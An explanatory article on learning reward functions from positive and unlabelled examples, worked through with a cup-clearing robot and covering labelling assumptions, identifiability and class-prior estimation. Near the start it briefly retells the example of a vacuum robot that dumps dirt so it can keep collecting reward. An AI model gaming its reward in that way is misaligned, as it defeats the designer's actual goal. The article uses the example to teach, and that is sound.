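# Learning reward functions from positive and unlabelled examples: what the data can and cannot identify about the intended goal

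## The problem: some outcomes marked good, the rest unmarked

Positive-unlabelled reward learning is the problem of inferring what a designer wants from a set of outcomes the designer has marked as good and a second, usually much larger, set left unmarked. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns by trial which actions earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent reaches or to each action it takes there. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect.

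Textbooks usually take the reward function as given, but in practice somebody has to write it, and it is easy to write a bad one. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) retells an old example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt can collect reward forever by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. Writing a reward function is even harder when the robot's input comes from cameras, because nobody can write down pixel by pixel what a tidy kitchen looks like.

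So designers often fit the reward function to human judgements instead. The learned reward model, usually a neural network, gives each outcome a number, even if no person has judged that outcome. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the usual practice for language models, in which engineers take an existing language model and train it to rate the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. Designers then train the policy to get high numbers from the reward model, even where those numbers are wrong.

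### Why the failures are missing

Designers often end up with only examples of good outcomes, rather than a set sorted into good and bad. When a person steers a robot arm through a task to demonstrate it, the recording normally ends in success because the purpose is to show a success. Fu and colleagues ask for even less than a demonstration. They use a set of images of the finished task, which show the desired outcome but not how to reach it. A classifier that separates desired from undesired states also needs examples of undesired states, and Fu and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to sample them.

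Part of the problem is that "not the goal" is rarely a natural category. Elkan and Noto (2008) encountered this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, working with a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They write that a biologist asked for examples of proteins that are not involved could only offer all the others. But some of those others belong in the database and have not been entered yet, and the purpose of the exercise was to find them. A designer who needs photographs of an uncleared table has much the same problem. There are endless ways to leave a table uncleared, and a random photograph of a kitchen might show a clear one.

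Software logs also lack negative labels, in this case because the interface gives users no way to record them. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of "liking" a product on a social network whose design rules out negative labels. Chat services record when a user copies an answer, and a copied answer was presumably useful. An uncopied answer is harder to interpret because, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a user may read a useful response without copying it, and users in open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, whether or not they are satisfied.

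### The cup-clearing robot

For example, a household robot clears cups from a table and logs the final state of each of 1,000 runs. Its owner has marked 140 of these states as good and left the other 860 unmarked.

| Where the cups ended up | Final states | Marked good | Unmarked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the cupboard | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.4 |
| In the dishwasher | 300 | 60 | 240 | 0.2 |
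| Hidden under a cloth | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 860 | 0.14 |

Marked states are positive examples, and unmarked states are unlabelled examples, which may be good or bad. The standard set-up depends on the assumption that the owner never marks a bad state, though real people sometimes do so by mistake.

Write x for the features of an outcome. In this log x is only the place where the cups ended up. The success probability, y(x), is the probability that an outcome with features x is one the designer would call good. It need not be 0 or 1, because the features leave things out: a cup in the dishwasher may stand neatly in the rack or lie in pieces at the bottom. The propensity, e(x), is the probability that a good outcome with features x gets a mark. The labelling rate, s(x), is the share of outcomes with features x that carry a mark, which is the last column of the table.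 An outcome carries a mark only if it is good and the owner also marked it, so

s(x) = e(x) · y(x).

The log shows the left-hand side. Everything the designer cares about is on the right.

Two more quantities summarise the whole log. The label frequency, c, is the share of all good outcomes that are marked. The class prior, α (η or π in some papers), is the share of the unlabelled pool that is good. Suppose the owner would call every cupboard state and every dishwasher state good, and no cloth state. Then 500 states are good. The propensity is 0.4 for the cupboard and 0.2 for the dishwasher, perhaps because she opens the cupboard more often. It is undefined for the cloth, which has no good states. Of the 500 good states, 140 are marked, so the label frequency is 0.28, which is the average propensity over the good states.

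The class prior, α, depends on which states are counted. Of the 860 unmarked states, 360 are good, so α is about 0.42. When all the data come from one log, the survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) instead defines α over the whole log, including marked states, which would give 500/1,000, or 0.5. Both numbers describe the same kitchen, but a formula written for one gives wrong answers with the other. Under either convention, we can use the number of marked states to calculate α from c, or c from α. On the whole-log count, for instance, c = 0.14/0.5 = 0.28.

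### Two explanations for every missing mark

Those last numbers come from an assumption about what the owner would say, not from the log, and other assumptions fit the log equally well.

As Bekker and Davis explain, an unmarked example may be bad, or it may be good but never marked. All 300 dishwasher states may be good, with the owner marking one in five. Or only half may be good, because she wants only dirty cups in there, and she marks two in five of those. The share of dishwasher states she marks is the same in both cases, since 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.5. None of the 500 cloth states is marked, which is what one would expect if hiding the cups is bad, but also if the owner has no objection to the cloth and never marks such states. Most people would dismiss the second explanation at once, but they would be relying on knowledge of kitchens that is not in the table.

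A million runs would estimate the dishwasher's 0.2 to several decimal places but still not split it into its two factors, because the factors are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Identifiability therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. Elkan and Noto, for example, assume random labelling, meaning that every good outcome has the same chance c of being marked.

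Bekker and Davis say that people often treat every unmarked outcome as a failure because this lets them use standard software, even though it is the most naive assumption available. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), a work on training agents from recorded data, says this creates a systematic bias that penalises the good examples among the unlabelled ones. If the owner likes both the cupboard and the dishwasher, this assumption penalises the robot for 360 runs in which it did exactly what she wanted.

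Real unlabelled pools can contain good examples. Elkan and Noto drew 4,906 records at random from SwissProt, a general protein database, after leaving out everything already in their specialised database. They had earlier found by hand that 348 of these records, about 7 per cent, belonged in the specialised database too.

### One log or two samples

The cup log is a single pool of outcomes, some of which are marked good. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario. Their example is personalised advertising, where users see many advertisements and click on some of those that interest them.

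Data can also come as two separately drawn samples, one of marked successes and one from the general pool. This is called the case-control scenario, after medical studies that compare a group of patients with a group from outside. Demonstrations usually produce this kind of data, because the person's successes and the robot's own runs come from different sources. Similarly, *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) has no reference answers or human preferences for training a small language model, so it treats the model's own sampled answers as unlabelled and calibrates their scores against a positive seed answer.

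Two separate samples determine the labelling rate only up to a constant factor, whereas a single marked log also determines its level. Suppose the owner keeps no marks in the log. Instead, she takes 140 photographs of kitchens she is happy with, 80 with the cups in the cupboard and 60 with the cups in the dishwasher. Separately, the robot records 1,000 final states in the same proportions as before: 200, 300 and 500. Dividing photographs by states again gives 0.4 for the cupboard and 0.2 for the dishwasher. But if she had taken 1,400 photographs in the same proportions, the division would give 4 and 2, which are not probabilities. Only the ratio is meaningful, and it shows that, relative to how often each state occurs, the cupboard appears in the photographs twice as often as the dishwasher. Elkan and Noto observe that a single log provides strictly more information, because it lets the analyst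 estimate the overall share of marked examples.

The unlabelled pool differs too. In the single log, it is the 860 states that remain after the owner removes 140 good ones. With two samples, it is all 1,000 states, so on the earlier supposition α is 0.5 under either convention. Bekker and Davis note that most methods can handle both scenarios but that the derivations differ, and they warn readers to check which scenario applies before interpreting results or using someone's software. The marks can be biased in either scenario. An owner who likes photographing her cupboard produces a lopsided sample of good kitchens, as does one who marks mostly cupboard states.

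### Neighbouring kinds of data

Learning from positive examples alone ignores the unlabelled pool and tries to draw a boundary around the marked examples. In Elkan and Noto's view, this throws away useful information and makes the result sensitive to tuning choices that nobody knows how to make well. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) gives some support to the first objection. It proves, for the settings it covers, that a learner needs a minimum number of unlabelled examples, which adding positive examples cannot reduce. If failures are labelled too, the problem becomes ordinary classification. In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two outcomes is better, so every judgement also marks one as worse, though Wang and colleagues point out that users have to interrupt what they are doing to give it.

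### Where the setting comes from

Statisticians encountered this problem before machine learning had a name for it. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) describes contaminated case-control studies, in which the supposedly healthy control group includes people with an undiagnosed disease, and cites 1996 work by Lancaster and Imbens on the same kind of data in econometrics. Ecologists face a version of it when they compare confirmed sightings of a species with other locations in the study area, where the species may or may not live.

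In machine learning, the usual starting point is Denis's *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (1998), which works within a standard theory of what a learner can achieve from random examples. It shows that learning from positive examples is possible only if the learner also receives extra information about the underlying distribution, and it defines a model that uses unlabelled examples. Elkan and Noto credit Denis with first stating the random-labelling assumption explicitly. The name "PU learning" began to appear in the early 2000s. Elkan and Noto added a variable for whether an example is marked, separate from the variable for whether it is good. Without this added variable, the product e(x) · y(x) is hard to write down.

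Reinforcement learning researchers began using the idea in 2019, at first for a different purpose. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao et al., 2019) compares robot policies using old recordings instead of new trials. Every action in a successful trial must have left success possible. In a failed trial, some actions may have made success impossible and others may have been harmless, and the recording does not show which. So the actions in successful trials are positive examples and all the others are unlabelled, even though their trials are known to have failed.

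*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) appears to be the first paper to explicitly use positive-unlabelled learning to learn a reward. It treats expert demonstrations as examples of success and the agent's own behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, because an improving agent will sometimes succeed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same idea to recorded trajectories, and Wang and colleagues' work on copied answers applies it to language models.

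### Three separate questions

Getting from the owner's log to a robot she would be glad to have involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which outcomes are good. This is a question about y(x), and it includes whether the unmarked dishwasher states are successes and whether covering the cups with a cloth counts as one. The second is what reward follows from y(x). Somebody who knew y(x) exactly would still have to decide whether an outcome with a success probability of 0.5 should earn half the reward of a certain success, and whether the robot should be rewarded once at the end of a run or for every second that the cups stay put. The third is what the owner meant by the marks. She may have marked the cupboard states because the cups were back where she looks for them, because they were out of the children's reach, or only because the table looked clear, in which case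 a table with a cloth over the cups might fairly well qualify too.

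## What the data determine if good outcomes are marked at random

Suppose the owner of the cup-clearing robot marks some of the good states at random. Whether she marks a state she considers good may depend on her mood or on whether the phone rings, but never on where the cups are. This is random labelling, known in the literature as SCAR ("selected completely at random"), and according to Bekker and Davis, most methods for positive and unlabelled data depend on it.

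The propensity e(x) is then the same constant c for every good outcome, so the equation for the labelling rate becomes

s(x) = c · y(x).

The central result of Elkan and Noto follows by dividing both sides by c: y(x) = s(x)/c.

The naive approach of treating every unmarked outcome as a failure therefore partly works. A designer can train an ordinary classifier to tell marked states from unmarked ones. Its output estimates s(x), which is generally lower than y(x), but by the same factor everywhere, so dividing the output by c gives an estimate of y(x). But the designer usually does not know c.

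### What the marks settle without c

Because the labelling rate is the success probability multiplied by a constant c, if the cupboard has a higher labelling rate than the dishwasher, it also has a higher success probability, whatever the value of c. Ratios are also preserved, so with labelling rates of 0.4 and 0.2, a cupboard state is twice as likely to be good as a dishwasher state. A labelling rate of zero means a success probability of zero, because the owner would have marked a share c of any good cloth states. Random labelling therefore rules out an owner who has no objection to the cloth but never marks it. It also rules out an owner who likes every cupboard state and every dishwasher state, since she would have marked both at the same rate.

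The data do not determine the level of y(x). The cupboard's success probability is 0.4/c, which cannot exceed 1, so c can be anything from 0.4 to 1.

| c | y(x), cupboard | y(x), dishwasher | y(x), cloth | Good states | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 140 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 175 | 0.175 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 350 | 0.35 |

Here α is the share of good states among all 1,000, including the marked ones. Every row predicts the same log, with 80 marks in the cupboard, 60 in the dishwasher and none under the cloth. A longer log would not help distinguish between the rows.

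The rows differ even more about the states without marks. Since the owner has already taken some good states out of the unmarked pile, an unmarked state is less likely to be good than y(x) alone would suggest. Elkan and Noto work out the probability as

((1 − c)/c) · s(x)/(1 − s(x)),

and use it as a weight, counting each unmarked example as partly good and partly bad. For an unmarked dishwasher state the weight is 0.375 if c is 0.4, but only about 0.06 if c is 0.8.

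The ranking is enough if a robot only has to choose between the cupboard and the dishwasher. But a robot that should call its owner whenever failure is more likely than success needs the level, because it should call her after every cupboard run if c is 1 and after none if c is 0.4.

Some performance measures can also be calculated without knowing c. A rule that accepts cupboard states and rejects everything else accepts 80 of the 140 marked states, or 57 per cent. The marked states are a random sample of the good ones, so the rule accepts 57 per cent of all good states in every row of the table. But the share of accepted states that are good is 0.4, 0.5 or 1, depending on the row. A designer can therefore obtain a classifier that accepts 95 per cent of good outcomes and as few others as possible without learning c. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*,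 prove a general version of this for a sample of normal cases, which correspond to good outcomes, and an unlabelled pool that might contain abnormal ones. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test for telling normal cases from the pool is also the best test for telling normal cases from abnormal ones.

The ranking stays the same even if the owner occasionally marks a bad state at random, although the labelling rates become less informative. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) treats positive and unlabelled data as a special case in which only one of two training sets contains examples from the wrong class. It shows that the order also stays the same when both sets are contaminated, provided that the errors are random and the two error shares add up to less than 1.

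### Why the class prior is not identifiable

Write f(x) for the share of all outcomes that have features x, f₊(x) for the same share among good outcomes and f₋(x) for the share among bad ones. Then

f(x) = α · f₊(x) + (1 − α) · f₋(x).

The log gives f directly, with values of 0.2 for the cupboard, 0.3 for the dishwasher and 0.5 for the cloth. Under random labelling, the marked states are a fair sample of the good ones, so the log also gives f₊, with values of 4/7 for the cupboard, 3/7 for the dishwasher and 0 for the cloth. Both α and f₋ remain unknown, and there are no labelled bad outcomes to help separate them.

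We can turn the bottom row of the table, which has 350 good states, into the middle row by picking half of the good states at random, all from the unmarked ones, and calling them bad. The remaining good states have the same proportions as before, and there are now 825 bad states, with 100 in the cupboard, 225 in the dishwasher and 500 under the cloth. The only other change is that the owner must have marked 80 per cent of the good states instead of 40. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general form of this argument, in which any α can be reduced to a fraction of itself if the good outcomes removed are added to f₋.

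In a single log, the share of good states can shrink only to 0.14, because the owner has marked 140 states and all of those are good. With separate photographs, the share has no such lower limit. Blanchard and colleagues note for their two-sample problem that the data do not even rule out that the whole unlabelled pool comes from the other class. For example, every cup the robot put away may have been chipped, so that it never produced a kitchen its owner would be happy with.

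However, α has an upper limit, because the good outcomes with features x cannot outnumber all the outcomes with features x. This means α · f₊(x) ≤ f(x) for every x. The largest possible α is therefore the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of f(x)/f₊(x) over the outcomes that good states can reach. This ratio is 0.2 / (4/7) = 0.35 for the cupboard and 0.3 / (3/7) = 0.7 for the dishwasher. The cloth sets no limit because f₊ is zero there. So α is at most 0.35, the value in the bottom row.

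### Four assumptions that fix it

Anyone who wants a single number has to assume something more, and the usual assumptions all select the ceiling. Dividing the mixture equation by f₊(x) shows why:

f(x)/f₊(x) = α + (1 − α) · f₋(x)/f₊(x).

The infimum of the left-hand side equals the true α only if f₋(x)/f₊(x) reaches zero or comes arbitrarily close to it. This means that success must be certain or almost certain for some outcomes. Bekker and Davis list four ways to assume this, from strongest to weakest.

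Under the assumption that the **classes do not overlap**, every kind of outcome is either always good or always bad, so y(x) is 0 or 1. The features must then record everything the designer cares about. A sharp photograph of the kitchen might come close, but the log entry "dishwasher" does not, because it omits whether the cup is intact. If good outcomes are also assumed to be marked at random, every kind of outcome that ever gets a mark must get marks at the same rate. In the cup log, the rates are 0.4 over 200 runs and 0.2 over 300. That difference is too large to be chance, so at least one of the two assumptions is wrong for this log.

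Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c implicitly depends on this assumption. They average the classifier's output over the marked examples. In the cup log, 80 of these states score 0.4 and 60 score 0.2, so the average is about 0.31, which is below the smallest possible c. It implies about 445 good states, with about 255 of them in the cupboard, although only 200 states ended up there. Their proof that the average equals c wrongly takes y(x) to be 1 for every marked example. A marked cupboard state is certainly good, but other cupboard states may not be. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, note that even with infinite data the method is right only when the classes do not overlap.

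The error can be small. In Elkan and Noto's synthetic test, the average was 0.1928 and the true value was 0.2. They also considered using the highest output instead of the average, but rejected it as too noisy because it depends on a single example. For the cup log, it would give 0.4, which is a possible value. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes another way to correct estimates of α that are too high, which is to rule out any value that would put more good outcomes somewhere than there are outcomes there.

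**A purely positive subset.** The data determine c and α if one part of the outcome space, called an anchor set, contains only good outcomes. If the owner is happy whenever the cups are in the cupboard, the labelling rate there is c, so c is 0.4, α is 0.35 and half of the dishwasher states are good. The designer needs only one kind of result that she would always accept.

*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) uses this idea in a setting where the learner chooses which examples to ask about. The algorithm keeps the candidate rules that agree with all the positive answers so far and discards those that look implausible on the unlabelled data. It then asks about examples that every remaining rule classifies as good and uses the share of positive answers as the labelling rate.

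**A purely positive function.** Suppose that some score computed from the features is at its minimum for every bad outcome and above it for at least some good ones. Any outcome that scores above the minimum is then good, so these outcomes form a safe region even if it has no simple description such as "in the cupboard". For a robot with a camera, the score might combine where the cup stands, whether it is upright and whether the rim is intact. The designer need not be able to write the score down, but the learning algorithm must be able to represent it. Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced this condition and called it separability, a name that Bekker and Davis find confusing.

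**Irreducibility** requires that the distribution of bad outcomes not contain the distribution of good ones as a component of a mixture. This means nobody could set aside a portion of the bad outcomes, however small, that has the same make-up as the good ones. The condition allows y(x) to approach 1 without reaching it. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example with two bell curves that both cover the whole number line. Suppose each kitchen gets a tidiness score, with equal spread for good and bad kitchens but a higher average for good ones. Bad kitchens occur at every score, but they become vanishingly rare relative to good ones as the score rises. The designer then needs outcomes she would almost always accept, but there need not be any she would always accept. With only three kinds of outcome, as in the cup log, y(x) cannot approach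 1 without reaching it, so irreducibility, too, requires that one kind of state that gets marks is always good.

Much of the literature treats irreducibility more like a convention than a fact about kitchens. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes choosing a canonical form, in which the two classes are as different as possible. In their 2010 work on novelty detection, Blanchard and colleagues similarly propose defining the share of abnormal cases as the smallest one that can explain the data. For a designer's goal, the convention amounts to calling as many outcomes good as the marks allow, which may be a sensible default but is not something the owner agreed to.

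### When every kind of outcome is sometimes bad

Irreducibility fails if something missing from the features can spoil any outcome. Suppose the robot chips the cups in half of its cupboard runs and dishwasher runs go wrong even more often, but the log records only where the cups ended up. The middle row of the table is then correct, so c is 0.8, 175 states are good, and no kind of state is reliably good.

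Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the exact size of the resulting error. If β is the infimum of f₋(x)/f₊(x), an estimator that looks for the largest admissible α converges to

α + (1 − α) · β.

In the example, the cupboard determines β. It holds 100 of the 825 bad states and 4/7 of the good ones, so β is (100/825) ÷ (4/7), or about 0.212. The estimator returns 0.175 + 0.825 × 0.212, or 0.35, which is twice the true share. The learner then takes c to be 0.4 and doubles every success probability. It assigns the cupboard a probability of 1 instead of 0.5, and the dishwasher 0.5 instead of 0.25.

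This optimism does not depend on the details of the example. An estimator that always chooses the ceiling gives the best kind of outcome a success probability of 1, or almost 1, even if that kind is mediocre. It still ranks the outcomes correctly, but a robot that relies on the probabilities themselves will not call its owner about the chipped cups, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

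The designer also cannot check the assumption from the data because, as Yao and colleagues point out, she has no sample of bad outcomes to inspect. Their remedy is to find the small region where bad outcomes are rarest relative to good ones, count the bad ones there as good so that the region is purely positive by definition, and estimate α for the altered problem. In the cup example, the region would be the whole cupboard and α would be 0.275, since the 100 bad cupboard states now count as good alongside the 175 that really are. That is still too high, but closer to the true value than 0.35. In their illustration, the method reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.01, and they report that it outperformed existing estimators on a range of real datasets.

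They also prove that regrouping leaves α unchanged if irreducibility holds and reduces the error if it does not. That result assumes that somebody knows which outcomes to move. A procedure that uses only the log must return the same number whether the cupboard is always good or good half the time, because the log is identical in both cases. Regrouping can make the learner somewhat less optimistic, which is useful if the designer suspects hidden failures, but she cannot use it to find out whether there are any.

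### What it costs to estimate the class prior

Many learning methods need α as an input, and researchers often assume they know it. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still makes this assumption, and refers readers who do not know α to estimators from 2015 to 2021. Estimating α is a case of mixture proportion estimation, the task of finding one component's share of a mixture from samples of the mixture and of that component.

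The ceiling suggests estimating α by dividing each region's share of the unlabelled sample by its share of the marked sample and taking the smallest ratio. Blanchard and colleagues' 2010 estimator uses this method, with margins for sampling error. If each share could be off by 0.05, for instance, the cupboard's bound on α rises from 0.2/0.571, or 0.35, to 0.25/0.521, or 0.48. Small regions can give tighter bounds, but the margins loosen those bounds more. The estimator balances these two effects, and under irreducibility it converges to the true α as both samples grow.

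The estimate of α may converge very slowly. Blanchard and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any sample size, some pair of distributions keeps the average error above a fixed constant. For example, an owner might be reliably happy only when the cups are in the cupboard with every handle pointing left, which happens in one run out of 10,000. The ratio falls to the true α only in those runs, and a log of 1,000 runs will probably contain none of them. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) also states that convergence can be arbitrarily slow under irreducibility alone.

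Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained the first convergence rate by also assuming that some set of outcomes contains only good ones, and that good outcomes fall in it with some fixed probability. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the size of the smaller sample; Yao and colleagues state the rate with an additional logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data of the scarcer kind. An owner with 140 photographs soon stops gaining anything from extra robot runs. The direct search over regions also becomes computationally unmanageable once outcomes have more than a few features.

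Ramaswamy and colleagues found a method a computer can carry out, which tries values of α, subtracts the corresponding share of good outcomes from the pool, and checks whether the remainder could be a real distribution. At α = 0.5, 286 of the cup log's 200 cupboard states would have to be good, leaving −86 bad ones, so 0.5 is too high. With continuous features, the method measures a geometric distance between the remainder and the nearest genuine distribution. This distance stays near zero up to the true α and then climbs. The error again shrinks like 1/√m if the functions the method can represent include a purely positive one. If they include only an approximation to one, the estimate may stay off by an amount that depends on how good the approximation is. On six standard datasets, with samples of 400 to 3,200, the method did about as well as its rivals or better on all but one. Users still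 have to choose by rule of thumb how steep the climb must be to indicate that α is too high.

With finite samples, every region gives an upper bound on α, but Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful lower bound that holds for all distributions, even under irreducibility, because bad outcomes can be arbitrarily hard to tell from good ones. They make an exception for problems with finitely many possible outcomes, such as the three places in the cup log, but it does not cover a robot that judges kitchens from camera images. That robot's designer can establish that at most a certain share of its runs went well, but the states she marked herself are her only guarantee that at least some share did.

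## What the data determine if marking depends on the outcome

The cup owner probably does not mark at random. She opens the cupboard every morning but looks into the dishwasher only when she has to empty it, so she has more chances to mark a well-placed cup in the cupboard than one in the dishwasher. This is feature-dependent labelling, or SAR ("selected at random"), in which the propensity e(x) can differ between kinds of outcome. Bekker and Davis give the example of sponsored search results, where an advertisement's position influences whether people click on it.

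Without the constant c, the equation s(x) = e(x) · y(x) contains two unknown functions. The propensity is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and y(x) therefore cannot be smaller than s(x):

s(x) ≤ y(x) ≤ 1.

The log supports nothing tighter than this. Take any function y(x) between the two limits and set e(x) = s(x)/y(x). This ratio lies between 0 and 1, so it is a legitimate propensity, and multiplying it by y(x) gives s(x) again. (Where y(x) is zero there are no good outcomes to mark, so e(x) does not matter.) Here are four owners who would all produce the same cup log, with the propensity in brackets after each success probability:

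| Owner | Cupboard | Dishwasher | Cloth | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both places, looks in the cupboard more often | 1 (0.4) | 1 (0.2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prefers the dishwasher | 0.4 (1) | 1 (0.2) | 0 | 0.38 |
| Marks every state she likes | 0.4 (1) | 0.2 (1) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Likes anything that clears the table | 1 (0.4) | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0) | 1 |

As before, α is the share of good states among all 1,000. The second owner is happy with every dishwasher state and only 40 per cent of cupboard states, yet cupboard states receive marks at twice the rate of dishwasher states. The log therefore no longer guarantees even the correct ranking, which it gave under random labelling.

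The fourth owner is easier to exclude. If every good outcome has some chance of getting a mark, a kind of outcome that never gets one is never good. This rules out the cloth and limits α to 0.5. Without that condition, α can be anything from 0.14 to 1.

The data also no longer determine the measures that did not require c. The cupboard-only rule accepts 57 per cent of good states under random labelling, but if marking depends on the outcome, that share could be as low as 21 per cent (80 of 380) or as high as 77 per cent (200 of 260), even with the cloth excluded.

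If the owner supplies separate photographs instead of marking the log, the lower limit on y(x) also disappears, because photographs give the labelling rate only up to a constant factor. We can conclude only that a kind of kitchen that appears in them is good at least some of the time. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) remark in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* that feature-dependent labelling fits naturally with a single log, and that most work on two separate samples assumes random labelling.

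### Testing whether the marks are random

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test of whether good outcomes are marked at random. If they are, the marked outcomes have the same mix of features as good outcomes in general. Since the unmarked good outcomes aren't identified, the test approximates the full set of good outcomes by starting with the marked ones and adding the unmarked outcomes with the highest labelling rates until the set's share of all outcomes matches the class prior. It then repeatedly assigns random marks within this set and checks whether the real marks look unusual by comparison.

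The designer has to supply the class prior α, and in the cup log the test result depends on its value. With α = 0.35, the stand-in set has 200 cupboard states and 150 dishwasher states. This 4 to 3 ratio matches the ratio among the 140 marked states, so the test gives no reason to doubt random labelling. With α = 0.5, the set has 200 cupboard states and 300 dishwasher states, and the test rejects random labelling. The usual ways to estimate α assume random labelling, so they cannot be used to check that assumption. Teisseyre and colleagues acknowledge that estimating α under feature-dependent labelling needs further assumptions.

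Switching to a more general method as a precaution can make learning slower and less accurate. In a comparison on seven datasets with random marks, a method built for feature-dependent labelling took roughly 3 to 14 times as long as one built for random labelling, and it was less accurate on four of them.

### When clearer successes get more marks

One way to recover the ranking is to assume that the owner is more likely to mark a good outcome the more clearly good it is. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, measure this clarity by the probabilistic gap, the probability that an outcome is good minus the probability that it is bad:

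y(x) − (1 − y(x)) = 2y(x) − 1.

The gap is 1 for a kind of outcome that is always good and 0 for a toss-up. The assumption is that the propensity rises with the gap. Since the gap rises with y(x), both factors of the labelling rate rise together, and the kind of outcome marked at a higher rate must have the higher success probability. Bekker and Davis think many applications satisfy the assumption naturally, since diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose and people click more on advertisements that interest them more.

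Under the assumption, the cupboard ranks first again in the cup log, but the size of its lead is unknown. Its labelling rate is twice the dishwasher's, and part of that difference now comes from a higher propensity. A cupboard state is therefore more likely to be good than a dishwasher state, but less than twice as likely. The assumption also excludes the first owner in the table, who likes both places equally and looks in one of them more often. Her case is quite ordinary, and applying the assumption to it produces a preference that she does not have.

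A ranking does not show where the good outcomes end. The result from He and colleagues implies that an outcome is more likely good than bad exactly when its labelling rate exceeds half the propensity of a borderline outcome (one with a success probability of 0.5). If the owner marks 30 per cent of borderline successes, the cut-off is 0.15 and both places pass. If she marks 50 per cent, the cut-off is 0.25 and the dishwasher fails. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, also learn a score that ranks outcomes by success probability, and they too need a suitable threshold to turn it into a classifier.

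A more specific assumption fixes the level. Rejchel and colleagues describe an existing method that takes the propensity to be a linear function of the success probability and assumes that some outcomes are always good. In the simplest version, the propensity is proportional to y(x). If the cupboard is always good, then e(x) = 0.4 · y(x), so s(x) = 0.4 · y(x)², and the dishwasher's success probability is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Assuming random labelling and an always-good cupboard gave 0.5, and both assumptions about labelling fit the log equally well. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, consider some existing assumptions about the labelling mechanism too restrictive and propose one they describe as more general.

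### When marking depends on only some of the features

A second approach, used in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018), assumes that the propensity depends only on a known subset of the features. This is realistic if, for example, the person marking the examples could not interpret raw sensor readings, or if part of the data was collected later.

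Suppose the cup log also records whether the owner was at home, and that this alone determines how likely she is to mark a good state. This example excludes the cloth states, which have no marks.

| Owner | Where the cups ended up | Final states | Marked good | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Cupboard | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| At home | Dishwasher | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Away | Cupboard | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
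| Away | Dishwasher | 250 | 25 | 0.1 |

The totals are still 80 of 200 and 60 of 300. But all good states within a group have the same propensity, so random labelling holds within each group and the rates there are comparable. These rates are equal, so the owner likes the dishwasher exactly as much as the cupboard. The dishwasher looked worse in the pooled log because the robot mostly used it while she was out.

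This lets us compare outcomes within a group but not between groups. The label frequency could be anything from 0.7 to 1 when the owner is at home and anything from 0.1 to 1 when she is away. Cups put in the cupboard while she is away might be fine every time, or only one time in ten, perhaps because nobody was there to stop the robot from chipping them. Each group needs its own version of the assumptions in the previous section. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) require every group to have a purely positive region, which they call local certainty. In their example of finding commercial web pages, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, regardless of which tags the labeller could see. If the cupboard is purely positive both when the owner is home and when she is away, the label frequencies are 0.7 and 0.1, and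 every dishwasher state is good.

All this depends on knowing which features drive the marking. If the place also affects marking, the equal rates prove nothing, because she might like dishwasher states half as often and mark the good ones twice as readily. If the relevant feature is missing from the log, as it was before the extra column, the groups cannot be formed. Teisseyre and colleagues say that modelling is then impossible without the missing variables.

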